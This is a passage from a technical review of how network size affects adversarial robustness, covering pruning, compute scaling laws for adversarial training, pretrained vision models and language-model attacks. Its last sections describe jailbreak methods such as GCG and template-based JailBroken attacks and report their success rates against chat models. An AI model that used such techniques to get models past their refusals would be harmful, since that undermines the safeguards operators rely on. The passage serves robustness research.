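S2AP, which Piras and colleagues added, makes the selection less sensitive to small changes in the scores. At each step it shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original scores. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (first four columns) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet (last column).

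| Weights removed | Weights left in ResNet-18 | HYDRA | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HARP with S2AP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 million | 49.36% | 49.36% | 49.36% | 36.82% |
| 80% | 2.2 million | 47.55% | 48.86% | 50.10% | 34.60% |
| 90% | 1.1 million | 46.76% | 49.47% | 50.34% | 25.61% |
| 95% | 560,000 | 42.95% | 48.29% | 49.50% | 22.07% |
| 99% | 110,000 | 36.10% | 42.24% | 42.98% | 15.75% |

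On CIFAR-10, pruning can remove 95% of a ResNet-18's weights with almost no loss of robustness. Most of this robustness was already in the surviving weights before the final round of training. When HARP removed 90% of the weights and left the others unchanged, robust accuracy was 49.42%.

Piras and colleagues also pruned networks with untrained weights. They gave a ResNet-18 random weights and learned only which ones to keep. It reached 34.90% robust accuracy with 95% of the weights removed and 32.66% with 99% removed. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore provide a good part of a network's robustness, even when their values are random.

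### Why studies of pruning disagree

Studies disagree on whether pruning makes networks more or less robust. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor et al., 2024) surveys pruning methods, classifies them by when and how they prune, and retests them on a common benchmark because the original evaluations were hard to compare. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in what researchers remove, when they remove it, how they choose it, and whether the network had ordinary or adversarial training.

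How to interpret a gain in robustness after pruning depends on how the network was trained. A network with ordinary training has almost no robust accuracy to lose, so pruning can only help or leave it about the same, while a robust network can lose a great deal. The method used to choose which weights to remove also matters. With 95% of ResNet-18's weights removed, HARP was more than five points ahead of HYDRA.

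The difficulty of the task may matter even more. Dangarikar and Merkel pruned a small adversarially trained MNIST network with three convolutional layers. Its accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 was 91.2% with all its weights and 89.6% with 80% of them removed, with no clear trend at the levels in between. When Piras and colleagues used HARP with S2AP, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall substantially only after more than 95% of the weights were removed, while on ImageNet it fell by almost a third with 90% removed. The same pruning method could therefore appear harmless on an easy dataset and destructive on a hard one.

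Small improvements over the original network may also come from extra training. The original network had only one round of adversarial training. The pruned networks in the table also went through a pruning stage and a second round of adversarial training, which for S2AP used a technique known to improve robustness by itself. The rise from 49.36% to 50.34% therefore doesn't show that removing weights makes a network more robust.

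### What the small networks reveal about capacity

If a pruned network is robust, then a robust solution with that many weights exists. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruning shows that about 560,000 weights can represent a classifier as robust as the one adversarial training finds with 11 million. This suggests that small networks fall short because of how they are trained. Distillation supports the same explanation, since a teacher raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than four points without any change to its architecture. A failed attempt at pruning or distillation proves much less, because a better method might have succeeded.

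However, a pruned network usually keeps most of its units and channels, even though it has far fewer weights. An ordinary network with 5% of ResNet-18's weights would have layers about 4.5 times narrower. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for robust memorisation is on the number of neurons in the first layer, which removing individual weights need not reduce. When Piras and colleagues used HARP to remove whole channels from VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from 47.37% at a stated sparsity of 4% to 37.38% at 15%. For ResNet-18 it fell only from 49.60% to 48.28%. Having few channels may therefore be a bigger obstacle to robustness than having few weights, at least in some designs.

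The large network is also what makes the good selection possible, and Bubeck and Sellke calculated how much this can help. Their law of robustness gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any network that fits noisy data below the noise level. Suppose a network keeps *s* non-zero weights out of *p*. There are at most $p^s$ ways to choose them, which adds at most *s* log *p* to the logarithm of the number of possible functions. The bound is the same as before, but with *s* log *p* in place of *p*:

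$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s\log p}} .$$

The bound depends on the original network's size, *p*, only through log *p*. When *p* is 11 million, log *p* is about 16, so choosing which weights to keep can lower the bound by a factor of at most about four.

In the earlier example with 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, 10,000 weights gave a lower bound of 10. To reduce it to 1 by selection alone, log *p* would have to be about 100, so the large network would need about 10⁴³ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke therefore conclude that distillation cannot avoid the limit set by their law unless the large network is exponentially large. If the student's architecture is fixed in advance, as in the distillation experiments on CIFAR-10, the teacher's size does not affect the bound.

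The theorem doesn't conflict with these experiments. Its constants are too loose to rule out any of the networks in them, and it applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training data. Training on an uncertain teacher's outputs does little to make the student fit that noise. To the extent that the unlearnable images act as noise for a small network, the theorem's requirement for more parameters doesn't apply to a student that leaves them unfitted.

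## How much computation does robustness cost at each model size?

Distillation and pruning both start from a large robust network, and training that network takes most of the computation. The total computation is the number of training images multiplied by the computation per image, which grows with the size of the network. Larger networks and more images both improve robustness, so a fixed amount of computation can be used to train a large network briefly or a smaller one for longer.

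### The cost of one training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the cost of a training step in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and costs about twice as much, so the total is three. Their adversarial training step used TRADES with a ten-step attack:

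| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient with respect to the weights, through both outputs | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An attack step needs the gradient only with respect to the image, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. With *k* attack steps, a TRADES training step takes about as much computation as 2*k* + 7 forward passes, and a step of adversarial training on attacked images alone takes about as much as 2*k* + 3. With ten attack steps, TRADES takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary training step.

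Most attempts to reduce this computation target the attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several: FreeAT uses one backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, YOPO approximates most of the attack using only the first layer, and FastAT takes a single attack step. Single-step training can end in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate on clean images but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained this way with perturbations of up to 12/255 had 80.23% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

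A method designed to prevent this collapse gave the same architecture 42.43% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained with ten attack steps. Judging by its layer sizes, a forward pass through this network takes about 1.1 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 10.5 billion for the WRN-28-10. Ten-step training therefore takes about 25 billion FLOPs per image on the small network, and single-step training takes about 53 billion on the large one. The two studies may differ in other settings, but the comparison suggests that a larger network isn't worthwhile if fitting it into the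 compute budget requires cutting the attack from ten steps to one.

### How robustness grows with size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generative models. The networks trained on almost every image only once. Image quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst.

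They then fitted a formula to the networks' loss on attacked test images:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited model size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. The fitted exponents are α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. For images of perfect quality, *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89 and *E* = 0.48. For the best generator's images, *E* rises to about 0.56 and *B* falls to about 7.5.

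In these experiments, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose by about 0.75 percentage points for each 0.01 drop in loss. With the best generator, increasing the model from 6 million to 316 million parameters lowers the first term of the loss from 0.158 to 0.061, which corresponds to a gain of about 7 points in accuracy. Increasing the training set from 5 million to 100 million images lowers the second term from 0.217 to 0.109, a gain of about 8 points.

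The formula probably understates how much size matters. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, because small networks gained less from the additional data than the formula predicted. Including those runs hardly changed the constants, but the smallest network's losses at the largest dataset sizes were still above the curve.

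The computation for a training run is close to

$$7822\,N D\ \text{FLOPs},$$

which was never more than 1% off in over 9,000 measurements. Training on 100 million images therefore takes about 4.7×10¹⁸ FLOPs with 6 million parameters and 2.5×10²⁰ with 316 million.

The factor of 7822 is 27 forward passes at about 290 FLOPs per parameter. The usual estimate for training language models is only 6*ND*, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per word or word fragment. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. The first of a wide ResNet's three stages works on a grid of 32 × 32 positions, so each of its weights takes 2,048 FLOPs. The grid is 16 × 16 in the second stage and 8 × 8 in the third, so each weight takes 512 FLOPs and 128 FLOPs respectively. Each stage has about four times as many weights as the one before, so all three take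 roughly the same amount of computation, and the average is about 290 FLOPs per weight.

### Smaller networks trained for longer

The formula gives a single best combination of *N* and *D* for each computation budget, and both should grow roughly with the square root of that budget. By this standard, the 2023 record holder on CIFAR-10, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on over three times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and its clean accuracy was almost the same (93.11%, compared with 93.25%). Better synthetic images may account for part of the gain.

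A network can be smaller still if it trains on more data. Let $N^*$ and $D^*$ be the best combination for some budget, and suppose we want the same loss from a network of size $sN^*$, where *s* is less than 1. The number of images has to rise to $tD^*$, where

$$\frac{A}{(sN^*)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(tD^*)^{\beta}}=\frac{A}{(N^*)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D^*)^{\beta}} .$$

At the best combination, moving a little computation from size to data or back makes no difference, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. Substituting this and solving for *t* gives

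$$t=\Big[1-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(s^{-\alpha}-1\big)\Big]^{-1/\beta} .$$

The table applies this formula to the 79-million-parameter network.

| Size relative to the best | Parameters | Images needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 million | 1× | 1× |
| 1/2 | 40 million | 2.3× | 1.14× |
| 1/4 | 20 million | 7.9× | 2.0× |
| 1/10 | 8 million | about 210× | about 21× |
| 1/20 | 4 million | no amount is enough | – |

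Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network takes about 10% more computation. The 14% in the table comes from their published exponents, which they rounded to two digits. By either figure, the first halving takes little extra computation, but the amount rises steeply with further halvings.

The expression in square brackets reaches zero at a certain size, and below that size no amount of data is enough:

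$$s_{\min}=\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\alpha}\approx 2.04^{-4.17}\approx 0.05 .$$

With unlimited data, a network 5.1% as large could reach the same loss. For the 79-million-parameter network, that is about 4 million parameters. Because α and β are almost equal, the size and data terms contribute about equally to the loss at the best combination of network size and data. Unlimited data removes the data term, so the size term can roughly double before the loss exceeds the target. The size term changes so slowly with *N* that doubling it takes a network about 18 times smaller. The constants *A* and *B* cancel, so the fraction depends only on the exponents and not on the quality of the images. The fit that includes the small networks' long runs gives 5.3%.

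The true minimum for this kind of network and training is probably higher than 4 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained no network that small, and their smallest networks did worse than the formula predicted when data were plentiful. A different training method, perhaps distillation, could lower the minimum. Accepting a lower robust accuracy also lowers it, because the best network for that target is smaller.

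Even the first halving of model size, which should take little extra computation, is untested at this level of robustness. The formula implies that a WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, could match the 71.59% robust accuracy with about 2.6 times as many images. The best WRN-28-10 on RobustBench reaches 67.73%, after training with 20 million synthetic images.

### Diminishing returns

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, on 500 million images. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time and 2.1 percentage points higher than their 79-million-parameter network. Training it took about 1.4×10²¹ FLOPs, nearly seven times as many as the smaller network.

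Debenedetti and colleagues had found similarly slow growth with a different approach. They trained 320 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 million to 266 million parameters, and varied the number of attack steps, the loss, the activation function, the length of training and whether to add a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and fitted

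$$\text{accuracy}\;\propto\;\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01} .$$

With this exponent, ten times the computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to the computation. The same exponent would have predicted a gain of 1.4 points for the step from 71.59% to 73.71%, so the two studies roughly agree despite their different training data.

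Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 with a robust accuracy of 63.58%, but got 59.92%. They checked their code and settings and could not explain the difference, which is more than twice the gain their formula predicts from ten times the computation. They trained each configuration only once, since one long run of a large network took over 16 days on four GPUs. Small differences between configurations may therefore be due to chance. Still, their results suggest that size matters more when training includes synthetic images. Without those images, the choice of loss and regularisation made a large difference to robustness.

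If the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues holds far beyond the sizes they tested, matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. They equate this to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024. The estimate extrapolates to some 700 million times the computation of their largest run, so it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Even so, scaling this method seems unlikely to reach human accuracy.

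### Why robust accuracy may stop near 90%

In the formula, a network with unlimited size and data still has a loss of *E*. This loss is 0.48 for perfect images, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, and 0.56 for images from the best generator, or about 84%. Unless the images improve, the highest accuracy the formula allows is therefore about ten points above the record.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group labelled the attacked versions of those images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

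On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the images on which the attack succeeded. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 images on which it failed, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit in the formula. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44.12% of the images on which the attack succeeded, which gives 85.31% on the whole test set under the same assumption.

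The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network, such as a dog where the label was "horse". In the others, they saw no clear object. On the remaining 9,273 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy is 96.46%.

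Three raters from the same research group are too few for a precise estimate of human accuracy. They also misread a few hundred of the clean images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The attack targeted a network, and one that targeted human vision might fool people more often. The agreement between the human estimate and the formula's limit could be partly a coincidence, since the formula does not include human perception. But the invalid images are a problem for the benchmark, because a network that classified images as people do would lose points on them. Such images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step training attack changed into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse".

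### Records since 2024

The official record for CIFAR-10 has barely changed since then. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first at a budget of 8/255, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first. *VanillaBench* (2026), published in July, lists 98 robust models in that table, none newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, a network from 2023 still led RobustBench in April with 42.66%.

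MeanSparse, the second entry for CIFAR-10, takes the 73.71% network and adds an operation that filters out small variations in its features. This raised the score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operation reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

A vision transformer that is not in the table has beaten the 2024 record. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViT-L/2, which has 302 million parameters, using TRADES and 50 million synthetic images. It reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Training ran for 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 500 million in total, the same as for the 2024 record. The network has fewer parameters than the WRN-94-16 but applies each of them at more positions. If a training step again takes as much compute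 as 27 forward passes, the run took about 2×10²¹ FLOPs, 1.5 times as many as the 2024 record.

Wu, Song and colleagues also varied model size and training length separately. Their ViT-B/2, with 85 million parameters, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000. The smaller transformer, trained three times as long, did slightly better than the larger one with similar compute. Bartoldson and colleagues found much the same for wide ResNets.

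*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher robust accuracy without adversarial training. Each unit in its network has a direction that rotates, and neighbouring units pull their directions into alignment over several steps. Because the starting directions are random, the paper uses a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, and it reports 76.63% robust accuracy. But adversarial images generated against an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.59%. An attack that uses the network's own gradients should reduce accuracy more than one built for another network, so AutoAttack must have missed many adversarial examples. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and the paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower it further.

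The result would still be remarkable if it held up under such attacks, because training took far less computation than adversarial training does. When the network was made more flexible by giving each unit's direction four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

Scaling has brought larger gains on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points with a very large transformer, ViT-g, and a dataset of about a billion images from the web. According to their published table of models, the network reached 71.0%. They limited the computation by using only two or three attack steps and training mostly on images 84 pixels wide, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel-wide images.

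### Where the parameters should go

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ considerably in robustness. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks of layers each. They trained all 125 combinations of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million parameters.

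The five most robust combinations all had one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust. Narrowing the stages had a similar effect, and again only the last stage could shrink without making the network less robust. The computation figures in the table are calculated from the layer sizes, and accuracy under attack is for 20-step PGD.

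| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, in the depth experiment | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% | 1× |
| WRN-34-10, in the width experiment | 46.2 million | 87.13% | 52.04% | 1× |
| Nine, seven and one blocks | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% | 1.14× |
| Last stage 40% as wide | 17.1 million | 87.03% | 54.28% | 0.72× |
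| Last stage 20% as wide | 12.7 million | 86.79% | 53.95% | 0.68× |

The last network has just over a quarter as many parameters as the original and is about two points more robust. The two results for the unchanged WRN-34-10 differ by 0.6 points, so the ranking among the three modified networks means little. Their lead over the original is probably real, though.

Huang and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant. For networks with random weights, they proved an upper bound on the constant that grows with width and depth, so extra capacity could make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input. This is weak support, because trained weights are not random and a network's actual Lipschitz constant may be far below the bound. The argument also applies to every stage, but only shrinking the last one helped.

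Overfitting might explain the pattern better. The last stage holds about three quarters of the weights, which a network can use to memorise its 50,000 training images. If so, a large last stage could become useful again with hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The results also fit Bereska and colleagues' finding that adversarial training removed features from the early layers of ResNet-18 and added them in the deep ones, so capacity seems to be scarcer in the early layers.

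Later studies also find that design matters but suggest different rules. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) recommends a depth-to-width ratio of 7 to 3 and introduces a new block that improved robust accuracy by about three points at several model sizes. Gains from design have been smaller at the top of the leaderboard, where a modified WRN-70-16 reached 71.07%, only 0.4 points above the standard version. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that replacing only the first step of a transformer, which normally cuts the image into square patches, with a few convolutional layers made it significantly more robust.

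### The cost of running the network

A network is trained once but may run billions of times, so the table lists the computation for a single image alongside robust accuracies from RobustBench and from Wu, Song and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 1.1 billion | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 10.5 billion | 67.73% |
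| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 23 billion | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | about 44 billion | 72.52% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 77.6 billion | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | about 106 billion | 73.71% |

ViT-B/2 has about as many parameters as WRN-82-8 but takes nearly twice the computation. It divides the image into 256 patches and applies almost every weight to each of them, so it uses about 512 FLOPs per parameter, compared with 290 for WRN-82-8. Wu, Song and colleagues emphasise that ViT-B/2 has a third as many parameters as WRN-70-16, but it uses only 44% less computation.

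The networks in the table also differ in how they were trained, which exaggerates the benefit of size at the small end. Gowal and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they used the same method to train the table's PreActResNet-18 and two larger networks. Moving from PreActResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 multiplied the computation per image by about ten and added 4.9 points, and moving from there to WRN-70-16 multiplied it by another seven and added 2.7 points.

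Training the 79-million-parameter network took as much computation as running it on about 9 billion images. A network half the size would take about 10% more computation to train but half as much to run on each image, so it would use less computation overall after about 2 billion images. A large online service could process that many.

On a phone or a camera, whether the network fits in memory and runs fast enough matters more than total computation. At four bytes per parameter, the WRN-94-16 takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and the PreActResNet-18 about 45 megabytes. Purification, a defence that repeatedly removes noise from each image before classifying it, is poorly suited to such devices because it adds computation to every classification.

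The results on where to place parameters are more useful for saving memory than for saving computation. Narrowing the last stage of WRN-34-10 to 20% removed 73% of the parameters but only 32% of the computation. Most of the remaining computation is in the first two stages, where Huang and colleagues found that cuts make the network less robust.

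## Does size have the same effect in pretrained vision models and language models?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from scratch. Developers usually pretrain widely used large models for a long time on a broad collection of images or text, then adapt them to particular tasks. Larger pretrained models tend to make fewer mistakes on altered inputs. The protection this gives against deliberate attacks depends on the attack and on whether the models have also had adversarial training.

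### Pretrained vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after a change. Their overall score averages six kinds of test:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
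- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons
- the object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- 19 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects
- paintings, embroidery, sketches and other artistic versions of the object

For a model with *N* parameters, the best-fitting line for this average, in per cent, is

$$\text{attack success}=141.2-13.4\,\log_{10}N ,$$

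so a model ten times larger has a rate about 13 points lower. The line gives 42% for a ResNet-50 and 20% for DINOv2-G, a model with 1.14 billion parameters that learned from unlabelled images. The measured rates were nearly 50% and 10.3%, so individual models can be many points away from the line.

These tests do not measure worst-case robustness. The masks and corruptions do not depend on the model, and the colour shifts are random, so none of these changes is chosen to fool a particular model. If only one of 1,000 possible changes to an image fools the model, a random test would find it once in 1,000 attempts on average, but a worst-case attack would succeed. A model can also fail much more often on some changes than it does on average. One version of CLIP had an overall failure rate of 24.0% but failed on 87.7% of images under the most opaque circles. Zimmerli and colleagues ran no gradient-based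 attacks and leave open whether the trend would hold under them.

Much larger models can still be fragile under optimised attacks. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 images that other researchers had altered, with perturbations of up to 16/255, to fool a different set of models. Accuracy fell from 63.5% on the clean versions to 27.0% on the altered ones for Llama-3.2-Vision (90 billion parameters), and from 57.0% to 13.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL (72 billion). An attack that used these models' own gradients would probably reduce accuracy further.

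In the sample of Zimmerli and colleagues, larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). A fit that includes both size and data predicts that attack success rate drops by 12.5 points with a tenfold increase in size, but by only 0.5 points with a tenfold increase in data. Pairs of models of the same size suggest that this fit understates the effect of data. Training a CLIP model with 428 million parameters on 2.5 billion images instead of 400 million lowered its attack success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%, whereas the fit predicts a drop of about 0.4 points. For BEiTv2, with 86 million parameters, adding a larger labelled dataset lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, ten times the predicted drop.

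DINOv2 provides better evidence of the effect of size because its four versions, which range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, all used the same 142 million images. The larger versions had lower attack success rates. But the choice of data can matter as much as a large change in size. Four CLIP models with 428 million parameters each had rates from 18.5% to 27.1%. According to the fit, a model would need about five times as many parameters to lower its rate by that much.

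Retraining can also help a small network make up for its size on a particular test. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) on ImageNet with a polygon mask over half of the images. They compared several models with six people on a denser mask that they had not used in the retraining. The retrained ResNet-50 and DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters, came closest to human accuracy. The ResNet-50's gains carried over to masks with other shapes and opacities, but not new colours.

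### What counts as an attack on a language model

An attack on a language model changes the text it reads. Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel of an image, so researchers usually limit how much text the attacker may add or how many attempts are allowed. An attack on a classifier, such as a spam filter, succeeds if it makes the model mislabel a text it had classified correctly, without changing the right label. An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the model complies with a request it should refuse, or obeys an instruction that someone has planted in a document. A successful defence makes these attacks rarely succeed, without lowering accuracy on ordinary text or making the model refuse harmless requests.

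The attacks vary greatly in strength. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose the added text, so it is roughly the counterpart of PGD. RandomToken adds text at random and is much weaker.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, mostly as classifiers. Classification let them compare very small models with large ones fairly, because both were accurate on clean text. On spam detection, for instance, the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, was at least 98.0% accurate, and the largest, with 11.6 billion, was at least 99.0% accurate.

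Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not always, more robust. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when models compared the lengths of two words. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

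### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples, adding 200 new ones in each round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate on spam detection fell below 5% for models of every size, including the one with 7.6 million parameters. A very small language model can therefore resist a strong attack on an easy task. These models already classified accurately when adversarial training began, which may have helped them avoid the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw in their smallest MNIST networks.

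Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, but more total computation, because each example took more computation to process. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) used the published data from these experiments to estimate how the total computation grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before examining any results, which guards against picking the analysis with the most striking answer.

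The main analysis covers spam detection with eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A model reached the target when the GCG attack succeeded on no more than 10% of examples in two consecutive tests and clean accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value. All 16 training runs, two for each size, reached the target. The computation they needed, including the search for attacked examples, grew with parameter count $N$ as about $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

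Every Pythia model processed the same 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in pretraining, so pretraining computation is proportional to *N*. The defence's share of it therefore changes as

$$\frac{N^{0.60}}{N}=N^{-0.40}.$$

The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. According to the fit, defending it takes about 33 times as much computation, but that computation falls from about 0.3% to 0.03% of the amount used for pretraining. The defence needs about a twelfth as many training examples for the largest model as for the smallest.

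These shares are tiny compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which takes roughly nine times the compute of standard training. The Pythia models needed only a short extra training stage after pretraining, and they had to withstand just ten added tokens on a task with two possible answers. The result does not show how much compute it would take to make a general chatbot robust.

The exponent also varied between tasks:

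| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra computation for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0× |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2× |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5× |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1× |

All four estimates are below 1, the value at which the defence's share would stay constant. But for word lengths, the wider interval, which accounts for multiple analyses, was too close to 1 for a verdict under the registered rule.

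The training schedule may have made the exponents too low. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, and in both cases the training attack grew stronger over the whole schedule. Small models therefore spent more rounds on weak attacks, which probably increased the training compute they needed. Canale repeated the spam analysis on the four smallest models, which all had the same schedule. The exponent was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether the schedule had lowered the original exponents.

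None of the models trained against RandomToken instead of GCG reached the target against GCG on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. Within this range of sizes, using a larger model did not make up for training against a weak attack. Howe and colleagues found that small models gained more than large ones from training against RandomToken.

Larger models had an advantage when the position of the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on spam examples with adversarial text at the end, then tested them with the text 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the adversarial text was at the beginning.

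Attackers can respond to more adversarial training by using more computation themselves. For a model of any given size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation, but less than twice as much, to maintain a 2% success rate. Attacks on larger models took more computation relative to the defence. If that trend continued, defenders of very large models would eventually have the advantage, but this extrapolates well beyond the models in the study.

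### Expensive and cheap attacks

The attacker's computation can also be a misleading measure of how much size helps. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) compared two attacks on chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One was GCG, and the other was JailBroken, a low-computation attack that puts a harmful request into ready-made templates. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of FLOPs, at which each attack first succeeded on half of the requests, and the success rate after ten steps.

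| Parameters | GCG computation | GCG success | JailBroken computation | JailBroken success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The computation GCG needed rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Much of this increase probably comes from running a larger model, since the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and GCG runs the model many times in each step. But GCG also succeeded less often against the larger models, so they were more resistant to it too. JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much computation against the largest model and still succeeded on 94% of requests, so an attacker would have little reason to choose GCG.

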